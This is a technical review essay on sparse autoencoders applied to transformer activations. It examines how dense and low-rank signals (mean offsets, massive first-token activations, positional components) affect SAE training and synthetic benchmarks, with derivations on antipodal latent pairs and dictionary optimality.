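# Dense and low-rank signals in transformer activations, and the synthetic tests of sparse autoencoders that leave them out

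## Sparse features, dense signals and sparse autoencoders

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of numbers for each one. Researchers call the vector for one token at one layer an activation. Each layer reads from a running sum, the residual stream, and adds its own output to it, so an activation from the residual stream holds what all the earlier layers have computed about a token and its context. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a test subject, this vector has 768 coordinates.

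Interpretability researchers want to know what the 768 numbers stand for, but reading them one at a time does not help much, because nothing in the architecture favors the coordinates of the residual stream over any other set of directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that if you apply an invertible linear transformation to the vectors and undo it in the weights that read them, the model behaves exactly as before. Researchers usually assume that a model represents each thing it keeps track of by a direction in the space of activations, called a feature, and the strength of that thing by how far the activation extends along the direction. The classic example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". When several features are active at once, the activation is their weighted sum.

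A space of 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs many more features than that. But the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, so projecting an activation onto one feature's direction gives that feature's strength plus a small error from every other active feature.

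The size of the error depends on how many features are active together. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.036. If 30 features of equal strength are active, the errors add up to roughly a fifth of one feature's strength, which a simple threshold can filter out. With 10,000 active, the error is more than three times a feature's strength, so superposition works only if most features are off most of the time.

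Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always on, the network stored the two most important in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, but the always-on case suggests that a signal present on every token would get a few dimensions more or less to itself.

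### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few features from a very large set, it should be possible to find the set by looking for directions that rebuild every activation from a few parts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with a network that has one hidden layer. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and the method has since become a standard tool. For an activation $x$ with $D$ coordinates, the SAE computes

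$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $f$ has one entry per hidden unit, or latent, and there are usually many more latents than coordinates. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how well the activation matches each latent. The encoder bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ has one number per latent, which sets how good the match must be before the latent fires. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per latent, which is the direction that latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a vector of $D$ coordinates that the SAE subtracts from every activation at the start and adds back at the end. Some designs skip the subtraction, which makes no substantive difference because the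 encoder bias can compensate.

Training minimizes the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while something keeps $f$ sparse. The main designs differ in what that something is.

- An L1 SAE adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' activations, which pushes weak ones to zero but, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out, also shrinks the ones that ought to stay on.
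- A TopK SAE, the design that Gao and colleagues use, keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero.
- A BatchTopK SAE, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so that $k$ is only an average, and replaces this rule after training with a single fixed threshold.
- A JumpReLU SAE, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a separate threshold for each latent and penalizes the number of latents above threshold directly.

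That number, averaged over tokens, is the SAE's L0. None of these rules limits how often any particular latent fires. Under a budget of 32 latents per token, one latent that fires on every token uses as much of the budget, on average, as a hundred latents that each fire on one token in a hundred. Some rules also let the number of active latents vary widely between tokens. In the BatchTopK SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues, some tokens had one active latent and others had more than 80.

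### The sparse model and the sparse-plus-dense model

The assumption behind all of these designs fits in one line:

$$x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a vector that is the same for every token. Each $d_i$ is a unit vector in the direction of one of $N$ features, where $N$ is larger than $D$. The coefficient $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this token, and is zero on most tokens and positive on the rest. An SAE closely matches this form, with $b_{\text{dec}}$ in place of $b$, the decoder columns in place of the $d_i$, and the latents in place of the $c_i$. Most synthetic tests also generate their data from this form, including the benchmark in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026).

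Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a theoretical reason to favor this model by adapting a theorem from earlier work on sparse coding. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most $k$ features, and no two different sums of that kind give the same activation. Then, given enough suitably varied examples, any two dictionaries that fit the data perfectly must agree, apart from the order and scaling of their columns. An SAE that fit the data perfectly would therefore have found the true features.

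Real activations appear to contain more than this. The position of a token in its context, for example, bears on almost every prediction, so a model has reason to carry it on every token. A fuller model adds room for signals of that kind:

$$x = b + Ug + \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i d_i + \varepsilon.$$

The matrix $U$ has $D$ rows and $r$ columns, where $r$ is small, and each column is a direction. The vector $g$ holds $r$ coefficients, which change from token to token, can be positive or negative, and are non-zero on almost every token. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is small noise with no structure that a dictionary could capture. The sum over $i$ is the same as before.

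The theorem does not cover activations of this form. Counting the columns of $U$ as $r$ extra features that are always on does not extend it to them, because $Ug = (UR)(R^{-1}g)$ for any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $R$, so many different sets of columns fit the data equally well. Without more information about $g$, the data determine the subspace that the columns of $U$ span, but not the columns themselves.

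### An offset, a signal, a frequent feature and a covariance

Discussions of "dense" structure in activations often conflate several things, which we can distinguish using a single direction $u$. The table shows four ways the coefficient along $u$ could behave over a large body of text, with made-up numbers.

| Coefficient along $u$ | Share of tokens where it is non-zero | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
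| Constant offset: always 3 | 100% | 3 | 0 |
| Signed signal: +3 or −3, equally often | 100% | 0 | 9 |
| Frequent feature: 3 on 40% of tokens, otherwise 0 | 40% | 1.2 | 2.16 |
| Rare, strong feature: 30 on 1% of tokens, otherwise 0 | 1% | 0.3 | 8.91 |

A constant offset carries no information about the token, and the decoder bias can absorb it completely. The average activation, or mean offset, is easy to measure, but it includes more than the constant offset. In the fuller model, the average equals $b$ plus $U$ times the average of $g$ plus the average contribution of every sparse feature, and the frequent feature in the table alone adds 1.2 to it. Subtracting this average also differs from some preprocessing with a similar name. Gao and colleagues, for instance, subtract from each activation the mean of its own coordinates, which generally leaves the constant offset in place.

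A signed signal that is always on belongs in $Ug$. Its mean in the table is zero, so no bias can capture it. Because latents are never negative, a single latent can follow only one side of the signal, unless the bias shifts the signal's whole range to one side. SAEs often represent such a signal with an antipodal pair, two latents with nearly opposite directions.

A feature that fires often is still an ordinary feature in the sum over $i$. It is off on some tokens, it has one sign when it is on, and one latent can represent it.

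Low-rank covariance is a property of a collection of activations, not a signal. The covariance matrix records how the coordinates vary together, and it has approximately low rank when a few directions hold nearly all of the variance. An always-on signal $Ug$ can produce this, but so can sparse features that tend to fire together, or a few strong features that fire rarely. In the table, the signed signal and the rare feature have almost the same variance. Finding a small subspace with most of the variance therefore doesn't show how often anything in it is active. That requires looking at the coefficients token by token. Similarly, a low-rank component in a synthetic dataset need not be an always-on signal. The low-rank matrix in SynthSAEBench only controls which sparse features fire together.

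### Scoring recovery

When an experimenter has planted the features, it is possible to check how well an SAE recovered them. One score concerns directions. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which Song and colleagues borrow from work on independent component analysis, pairs each latent with a planted feature so that the pairs agree as well as possible:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \lvert \cos(w_j, d_i) \rvert.$$

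Here $w_j$ is the decoder column of latent $j$, $n$ is the smaller of the number of latents and the number of features, and $M$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings of size $n$. A score of 1 means that every latent, or every feature if there are fewer features, has an exact partner. The one-to-one restriction may matter less than it seems for ordinary latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared the dictionaries of separate training runs and found that taking the closest match for each latent gave almost the same matched set, with an overlap of 0.978. The restriction does matter for an antipodal pair, because both latents lie on the same line and only one can be paired with the feature on that line.

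Chance agreement can also raise the MCC, especially in low dimensions. Song and colleagues planted 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time, and reported an MCC of 0.97 for a TopK SAE and 0.63 for an L1 SAE. Two random directions in 8 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.29, and choosing the best pairing raises the average further for a random dictionary, so 0.63 is a weaker result than it looks. In 768 dimensions, the average for a random pair is only about 0.03.

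The other score measures how well each latent's firing matches a planted feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assign each latent to the planted feature with the closest direction and treat the latent as a detector for it. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is active, and recall $R$ is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, and the benchmark reports the average over all latents.

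F1 works well for features that are mostly off. A useless latent that fires on every token gets an appropriately low F1 of about 0.02 on a feature present on 1% of tokens, but it gets 0.57 on a feature present on 40% of tokens. Any latent that always fires gets an F1 of 1 on a signal that is never off, whether or not its value follows the signal. MCC and F1 can therefore measure how a dense component affects the recovery of the sparse features around it, but measuring recovery of the dense component itself requires something else, such as a comparison of subspaces.

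### Dense latents

The activation density of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which it fires, and a dense latent is one with a density above 10%. This threshold is an arbitrary convention, used by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* and earlier by Rajamanoharan and colleagues. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of latents were dense, which is fewer than 80. Those SAEs had an L0 below 100, so the average latent fired on less than 0.08% of tokens, and a dense latent fired more than a hundred times as often.

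A dense latent is a property of a trained SAE, while the dense component $Ug$ is a hypothesized part of the activations, and either could exist without the other. One question is whether an SAE trained on activations that contain $Ug$ still finds the directions $d_i$ and has latents that fire when those features are active. This is hard to check in real models because their true features are unknown, and most synthetic datasets with known features leave $Ug$ out.

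The other question is whether dense latents follow something the language model itself represents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more of them in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in Gated SAEs, an older design, and found them harder to interpret than other latents, which makes them look like a by-product of training. They expected that changing the loss could reduce the number of dense latents, but added in a footnote that JumpReLU SAEs might then lose their advantage in reconstruction. Sun and colleagues argue that dense latents reflect dense signals already present in the residual stream. If they are right, a loss that suppresses dense latents would make the SAE look cleaner but leave out part of the model's computation.

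## Dense signals measured directly in transformer activations

Testing Sun and colleagues' claim requires evidence that doesn't come from SAEs, since the SAE is the tool in dispute. Researchers can average activations, measure their lengths and compute their covariance without training a dictionary, and did so years before anyone applied SAEs to language models. They usually analyze covariance with principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the average activation, then finds the direction with the most variance (PC1), the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance (PC2), and so on.

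### The mean offset

Mu and Viswanath observed in 2018 that trained word vectors share a dominant average direction and a few top principal components, which encode word frequency more than meaning. Ethayarajh found in 2019 that the activations of BERT and GPT-2 are similarly lopsided across layers. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reviews both findings and reports that, among six recent models, GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times as lopsided as the next most lopsided.

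One way to measure the offset is to average the cosine between pairs of activations. If we scale $n$ activations to unit length, the average over all pairs equals the squared length of their mean:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(x_i,x_j)=\Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{x_i}{\|x_i\|}\Big\|^2.$$

An average cosine of 0.5 between activations means that their shared vector accounts for half of their squared length. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) applies this measure to the residual stream. All four sizes of GPT-2 had a shared vector at every layer, and it grew in the last few layers. GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B also had substantial shared vectors, while the Llama-2 models had much smaller but nonzero ones.

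*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) reports lengths for BERT's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and the offset is already large there. Across 29,528 embeddings, the average length is 1.410 and the mean vector has length 0.937, so the offset makes up about 43% of the mean squared length. However, the average length after subtracting the mean vector is 1.176, which is more than those figures predict and implies a share nearer 30%.

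The pattern is similar deep in a network. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) examines the input to the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, in layer 27 of Qwen3-0.6B. Nearly every token's vector had a positive cosine with the mean vector, while cosines with the second-strongest direction alternated in sign. The mean also aligned most closely with the strongest direction of the uncentered data. An analysis without centering will therefore tend to find the mean offset first. PCA subtracts the mean before finding directions, so PC1 in the measurements below is never simply the offset.

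### Massive activations and the first token

Some individual coordinates, called outlier or rogue dimensions, are far larger than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed that a few of them can dominate measures of similarity between activations while contributing little to the model's behavior. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, predicted how a token's average activation changes from layer to layer and found that the predictions improved when they left out such dimensions.

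A massive activation is an extremely large value in a single coordinate of an activation vector, and it occurs on only a few tokens. The term comes from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), which loosely defines it as a magnitude above 100 that is also at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same vector. In Mixtral-8x7B, the largest value reached 7,000, against a median of about 0.3.

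The affected token is usually the first one. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) finds very long activations, especially at the first token, in every model it checks from the LLaMA2, LLaMA3.1, LLaMA3.2, Phi3 and Qwen2 series. Within one model, they all point in nearly the same direction. The effect does not require the special start token that many models receive before the text. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes a test that placed each token in the vocabularies of GPT-2 and LLaMa first, and the spike in activation length was not limited to the start token. One exception is Mistral-7B, which, according to *House of Cards* (2024), has its massive activations at the first period in the text when there is no start token. Adding a start token at the beginning moves them to that token.

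In these models, each token's attention (the step that gathers information from other tokens) covers only itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) point out in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that its activation at every layer therefore depends only on which token it is. When that token is always the same start token, the activation is a constant, and later tokens can attend to it without picking up any information about the text. In Llama-3.2-1B, the attention heads (parallel units that each compute attention) that drew most on the first token produced similar outputs across texts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.14 for the heads that drew on it least.

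*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the spike to one layer, mainly to its feed-forward block, which amplifies the first token to hundreds or thousands of times the level of other tokens. The spike also seems to depend on how layers add their output to the residual stream. In *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026), a standard transformer developed massive activations after its seventh layer, while two designs that combine layer outputs differently developed no significant ones.

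These few tokens can dominate the covariance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran PCA on activations from 128 passages of up to 128 tokens each from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then repeated the PCA without the first position and without special tokens such as the start token. The table gives the share of variance along PC1 at the middle layer of each model.

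| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, about one token in 77 accounted for nearly all of the variance. This matches the "rare, strong feature" in the earlier table of made-up coefficients rather than an always-on signal, despite a PC1 share of 97%.

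The Pythia and Qwen-2.5-7B rows look different, but the explanation may be similar, at least for Pythia-160M. In a separate measurement on passages of fixed length, Delisle and Tan found that PC1's share of the variance fell from 87.6% with 128 tokens to 66.6% with 512 and 33.0% with 2,049. The ratio of PC1's variance to all other variance was therefore about 7, 2 and 0.5, falling roughly fourfold each time passage length quadrupled. A fixed number of outlier tokens per passage would produce this pattern, whereas an always-on signal would not. Dropping the first token lowers PC1's share only to 80.0% with 128 tokens and 55.0% with 512, which suggests that Pythia-160M has other outlier tokens.

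Qwen3-8B-Base, a newer model than the Qwen in the table, is closer to GPT-2. When Delisle and Tan removed the roughly 0.8% of tokens whose activations were more than five times as long as the median, PC1's share fell from 99.7% to 2.9% at layer 7 and from 99.1% to 2.5% at layer 18.

SAE training minimizes squared error, so these tokens have a disproportionate effect on it. If a token's activation is 30 times as long as usual, a 1% reconstruction error adds as much to the loss as a 30% error on an ordinary token. The content of these activations is often constant, so little is lost by excluding them. Three public collections of SAEs, Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope, exclude start, end and padding tokens. A fourth, Qwen Scope, instead excludes activations of extreme length from its training data. The table suggests that filtering by length is safer, because excluding special tokens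 would not have helped with the Pythia models or Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Position

The first token is an extreme case of a wider pattern, in which part of an activation depends on where the token stands. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separate that part by averaging. They take many texts of equal length and write the activation at position $t$ of text $c$ as

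$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the global mean (the mean offset). The vector $\text{pos}_t$ is the average activation at position $t$ over all texts, minus $\mu$. The vector $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average activation over all positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$, and $\text{resid}_{c,t}$ is the remainder. As in a two-way analysis of variance, the cross terms cancel when we average over all texts and positions, so the mean squared length of $h$ is the sum of the mean squared lengths of the four parts.

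Song and Zhong found that the position vectors trace a smooth curve through a space of only about 8 to 13 dimensions. In GPT-2, the estimated dimension averaged 11.4 across layers, out of 768. The context vectors $\text{ctx}_c$ grouped by topic. In GPT-2, their average cosine was 0.44 between texts in the same group and 0.10 between texts in different groups. Position and context vectors were nearly perpendicular in GPT-2, with an average cosine of 0.05, but the average in Llama 2 was between 0.19 and 0.32.

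To measure the size of the position part, they compared how far the position vectors extend along their strongest direction with how far the centered activations extend along theirs. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the ratio was 0.84 for GPT-2, 0.78 for BERT, 0.30 for BLOOM and 0.14 for Llama 2. Squaring these length ratios gives ratios of variance, roughly 0.7 for GPT-2 and about 0.02 for Llama 2. GPT-2 and BERT add a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings, and the other two do not, which probably explains much of the gap. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) uses a similar split but keeps context and remainder together as one "semantic" vector.

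Llama 2 and most models since encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, so that the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them and not on their absolute positions. Ruscio and colleagues nevertheless found traces of absolute position in the attention scores of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. The effect was mostly on the first five tokens and was small after the first 25. Part of it arises because tokens attend only to earlier ones, so early tokens have fewer tokens to attend to. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the rest to the residual stream. Replacing the start token's embedding in Llama-3.2-3B removed 40% of the residual-stream part at the earliest positions.

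A signal can account for little of the variance in activations and still be easy to decode from them. Delisle and Tan fitted regressions that predict a token's position from its activation, using passages of up to 128 tokens. On held-out text, the regressions explained between 91% and 99% of the variance in position for all eight models they tested, including 95% for Llama-3.1-8B.

These measurements don't prove that every activation carries a separate position signal of the kind represented by $Ug$. Averaging over texts also picks up sparse features that fire more often at some positions than others, such as a feature for the opening of a sentence. Similarly, $\text{ctx}_c$ includes the average contribution of every feature that fires often in a given text, such as football features in a text about football.

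### Principal components by layer

The variance shares change a lot with depth. Delisle and Tan computed them at each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, numbered from 0. PC1 accounted for 5% of the variance in the embeddings, 10% after layer 0, 21% after layer 1 and 59% after layer 2. Its share reached 93% by layer 3 and stayed above 87% through layer 8. It then fell to 45% at layer 10, rose to 64% at layer 11, and dropped to 6% after the normalization step before the output. PC2 never accounted for more than 8%. In untrained copies of the model, PC1 accounted for between 4% and 5% at every layer, so the concentration develops during training.

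Other models do not follow the same course. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 held 93% of the variance at the middle layer and only 11% at the last. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the variance was still concentrated at the final layer, as it was at the middle one. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) summarizes each spectrum by its participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_k \lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2},$$

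where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$th principal component. The ratio is 1 if a single direction holds all the variance, and 50 if 50 directions share it equally. At the final layer it was 1.4 for GPT-2 small, which means that PC1 held between 71% and 85%. For GPT-2 medium it was 1.17, while the Pythia and Qwen models had values of 23 or more.

*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) covers six models with between 6 and 32 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 27B. The first 30 components held between 40% and 90% of the variance, in spaces with thousands of dimensions. The activations came from prompts that contain worked examples of a task, which are more repetitive than ordinary text. The procedure first scales each activation to unit length, so no token could dominate by its size. A few dozen directions can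 therefore hold much of the variance even when outliers are controlled. But sparse features that occur together also produce a covariance of approximately low rank, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show with word counts from real text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*.

### Splitting the squared length

The measurements above come from different models and layers, so we use a made-up example to show how they fit together. Suppose that every text has 128 tokens and that, excluding the first token of each text, the mean squared length of an activation is 10,000, so a typical length is about 100. The offset has length 60 and accounts for 3,600 of the 10,000. The position part accounts for 800 on average. We subtract both and run PCA on the rest. The top ten components account for 2,000, which leaves 3,600.

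Now add the first token, and let its activation be the same in every text, with length 3,000 and perpendicular to the offset.

| Part | First token left out | First token included |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 3,600 (36%) | 4,093 (5%) |
| Position | 800 (8%) | 70,585 (88%) |
| Next ten principal components | 2,000 (20%) | 1,984 (2%) |
| Remainder | 3,600 (36%) | 3,572 (4%) |
| Mean squared length | 10,000 | 80,234 |

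The other 127 tokens are unchanged, but the position part now accounts for 88% of the squared length, because the averaging method counts anything that happens at the same place in every text as position. If we run PCA on all the activations without first subtracting the position part, PC1 explains about 92% of the variance. The offset also now includes 1/128 of the first token's activation, a vector of length 23 that no ordinary token contains, and centering the data subtracts that vector from every token.

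The length of 3,000 is plausible. We can calculate from the GPT-2 row in the table of PC1 shares that the first token's activation is 45 to 50 times as far from the other activations as a typical one of those is from their average. In the made-up case, this ratio is about 38.

### Variance and use

A direction's share of the variance doesn't show whether the model uses that direction. Testing this requires changing the activations and measuring the effect. Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's coefficient along PC1 with the average coefficient and measured the model's prediction loss, in nats per token. The loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2, from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Doing the same to a random direction changed the loss by less than 0.02, so these models do depend on PC1.

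They then tried a gentler edit, replacing the PC1 coefficient with its average at the same position in the text. In GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and both Gemma 2 models, the loss stayed within 0.005 of its original value. Those models need the large value at the first token, but don't seem to depend on PC1's variation among tokens at the same position. In Qwen-2.5-7B the loss still rose to 4.44, so the coefficient on particular tokens matters there.

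Beyond PC1, the link between variance and effect is weak. PC2 of GPT-2 holds at most 3.3% of the variance, since PC1 holds 96.7%, yet averaging out PC2 raised the loss by 0.29, more than a third of the increase from averaging out PC1. In Gemma-2-9B, averaging out PC2 slightly improved the predictions. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* reports that the eight directions with the most variance had only a fifth of the effect of random directions. Keeping only the top 32 principal components of GPT-2's final layer raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 29 to 269, although those components hold nearly all of the variance.

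## What a sparsity constraint does to a dense signal, in theory

An SAE has no separate term for the dense component $Ug$. It can represent $Ug$ with latents, which are nonnegative and share a limited sparsity budget, or leave it in the reconstruction error. For a single dense coordinate, we can calculate exactly which choice gives the lower loss.

### Why a signed coordinate takes two latents

Consider activations of the form $x = gu$, where $u$ is a fixed unit vector and $g$ is a signed coefficient with mean zero. If the decoder bias is zero, a latent $f \ge 0$ with direction $u$ can match $g$ only when $g \ge 0$.

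One way to cover the negative side is to move the bias down to the lowest value that $g$ ever takes, say $-M$, so that a single latent with $f = g + M$ covers the whole range. The other is to add a second latent with direction $-u$:

$$f_+ = \max(g, 0), \qquad f_- = \max(-g, 0), \qquad g = f_+ - f_-.$$

An L1 penalty is proportional to the size of the activations. The single latent has an average activation of $M$, and the pair has an average total of $\mathbb{E}|g|$. If $g$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, then $\mathbb{E}|g|$ is about $0.8s$. The lowest of a million draws is around $-4.9s$, so $M$ is about $4.9s$, and the single latent's penalty is about six times the pair's.

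If the penalty instead counts active latents, both schemes use one latent per token as long as every value gets coded. The pair reconstructs the signal better once the SAE can leave some values uncoded. Leaving out a value adds the least error when the value is close to the bias, and the pair puts the bias in the middle of the distribution, where values are most common. If each scheme fires on 32% of tokens, the pair leaves 20% of the variance uncoded, and the best single latent leaves 33%.

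Sparsity does not require latents to be non-negative. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that the activation rules of L1, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs all follow from one step of a standard sparse-coding algorithm, but only with an added ban on negative values. Lifting the ban in TopK gives a rule that keeps the $k$ largest latents by absolute value, so one latent can code both sides of $g$. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes another signed design, with a learnable dead zone around zero for each latent. A signed latent replaces an antipodal pair with one dictionary column, but it does not reduce the number of active latents, because the two members of a pair never need to fire on the same token. Sun and colleagues found that antipodal pairs disappear from trained SAEs under the absolute-value rule.

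### Why each member fires on at most half the tokens

Suppose the loss is the squared error plus $2t$ times the total activation, and the bias along $u$ can take any value $\beta$. At the minimum of this loss, neither latent fires on a value within $t$ of $\beta$. On any other value, one latent fires, and its activation is the value's distance from $\beta$ minus $t$. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the fractions of tokens on which each latent fires, and $p_0 = 1 - p_+ - p_-$ the fraction on which neither does.

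Now raise $\beta$ by a tiny amount $\delta$ and adjust the latents so that the reconstruction of coded tokens doesn't change. Each token on the positive side needs $\delta$ less activation and each token on the negative side needs $\delta$ more, so the penalty changes by $2t\delta(p_- - p_+)$. On the uncoded tokens, the squared error changes by $-2\delta$ times the average of $r = g - \beta$ over those tokens, weighted by $p_0$. At the best $\beta$ the two changes cancel:

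$$t\,(p_+ - p_-) = -\,p_0\,\mathbb{E}[\,r \mid \text{uncoded}\,].$$

Since $|r| \le t$ on uncoded tokens, the right side is at most $t p_0$. So $p_+ - p_- \le 1 - p_+ - p_-$, which gives $p_+ \le \tfrac12$, and the same argument gives $p_- \le \tfrac12$. When $t$ is small, almost every token is coded, $p_+$ and $p_-$ are equal, and the best bias is the median of $g$.

This proof depends on the L1 penalty. With a fixed penalty per active latent, as in a JumpReLU SAE, coding a value far from the bias adds no more to the loss than coding a nearby one. The best bias is therefore the one where leaving values within $t$ of it uncoded lowers the loss the most. For small $t$, that is the most common value of $g$ rather than the median. If $g$ is roughly symmetric, the two are the same, and each latent again fires on at most about half the tokens. But if $g$ has a distribution like an exponential,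 with its peak at the lowest value and a long tail above, one latent fires on nearly every token.

### Optimality conditions for any data

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) works out what any minimum of the L1 loss must look like, without assuming that sparse features generated the data. The analysis leaves out the encoder and minimizes the loss directly over the dictionary, the bias and a separate non-negative code for each token.

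For data on a single line, the optimum needs at most two latents, with opposite directions, however many are available. A small clump of very large values does not get its own latent, though Dorrell had wondered whether it would. Activation can move between two latents with the same direction without changing the reconstruction or the penalty, so a third latent cannot improve the solution. In a simulation with ten latents, only two ended up active, although other solutions that use more are equally good.

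With a small penalty, one latent is enough if the value is at its minimum on more than half the tokens, because the median is then that minimum. One latent is also enough if the value is at its maximum on more than half the tokens. Suppose a feature is either 0 or 3 and is present on 60% of tokens. The median is 3, so the bias absorbs the feature, and the only latent that fires has direction $-u$ and marks the 40% of tokens where the feature is absent. An interpretability researcher reading that latent's top examples would be looking at tokens whose common property is a missing feature.

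Dorrell argues that the theory matches an observed ceiling of 50% on the density of dense latents. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Sun and colleagues give the range of 10% to 50% in their introduction as a summary of earlier work. Their main SAEs also use JumpReLU, for which the ceiling follows from the theory only if the signals are roughly symmetric.

Clumps do matter once the data have two or more dimensions. If the dictionary is large enough, each token activates at most one latent at a global minimum. If a token activated latents with directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ by amounts $a_1$ and $a_2$, a single latent pointing along $a_1w_1 + a_2w_2$ could produce the same reconstruction, and by the triangle inequality its activation would be at most $a_1 + a_2$. The smallest dictionary that reaches the global minimum therefore has one latent for each distinct ray from the bias through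 a data point further than $t$ away. For a small penalty, the best bias is the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data.

A sparse autoencoder uses three latents for three tight clumps at the corners of a triangle, even though two directions span the plane. If one clump holds more than half the tokens, the bias is located there and only the other two clumps need latents. In Dorrell's simulation, points arranged in a two-dimensional cross took up four of the thirty available latents, one for each arm.

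A two-dimensional Gaussian cloud has no clumps, and each point lies in its own direction from the origin, so adding latents always helps a little. With four latents, in antipodal pairs on two axes, each token needs two active latents, and each latent fires on about half the tokens. With twelve latents spaced 30 degrees apart, one active latent per token captures about 98% of the variance, and each latent fires on about 8% of tokens. None of the twelve would count as dense under the 10% threshold, even though the signal is active on every token. This approach soon becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows, since giving every token a latent within 15 degrees would take more than a million latents in ten dimensions.

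Dorrell also derives conditions on the relation between latents. In the pairwise form, on at least one token where latent $k$ is off, latent $j$ must reach at least $1 - \cos\theta$ times its average activation over all tokens, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two decoder directions. For an antipodal pair, this factor is 2. A latent that fires at a fixed strength on a fraction $p$ of tokens peaks at $1/p$ times its average, so it can meet the antipodal condition only if $p \le \tfrac12$, the same ceiling as before.

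A latent $j$ that fires only when latent $k$ is on cannot meet the condition unless the two directions coincide. This is a problem for a latent that is on nearly all the time, because many sparse latents would fire only while it was on. Each member of an antipodal pair is off for at least half the tokens, so other latents can fire without it.

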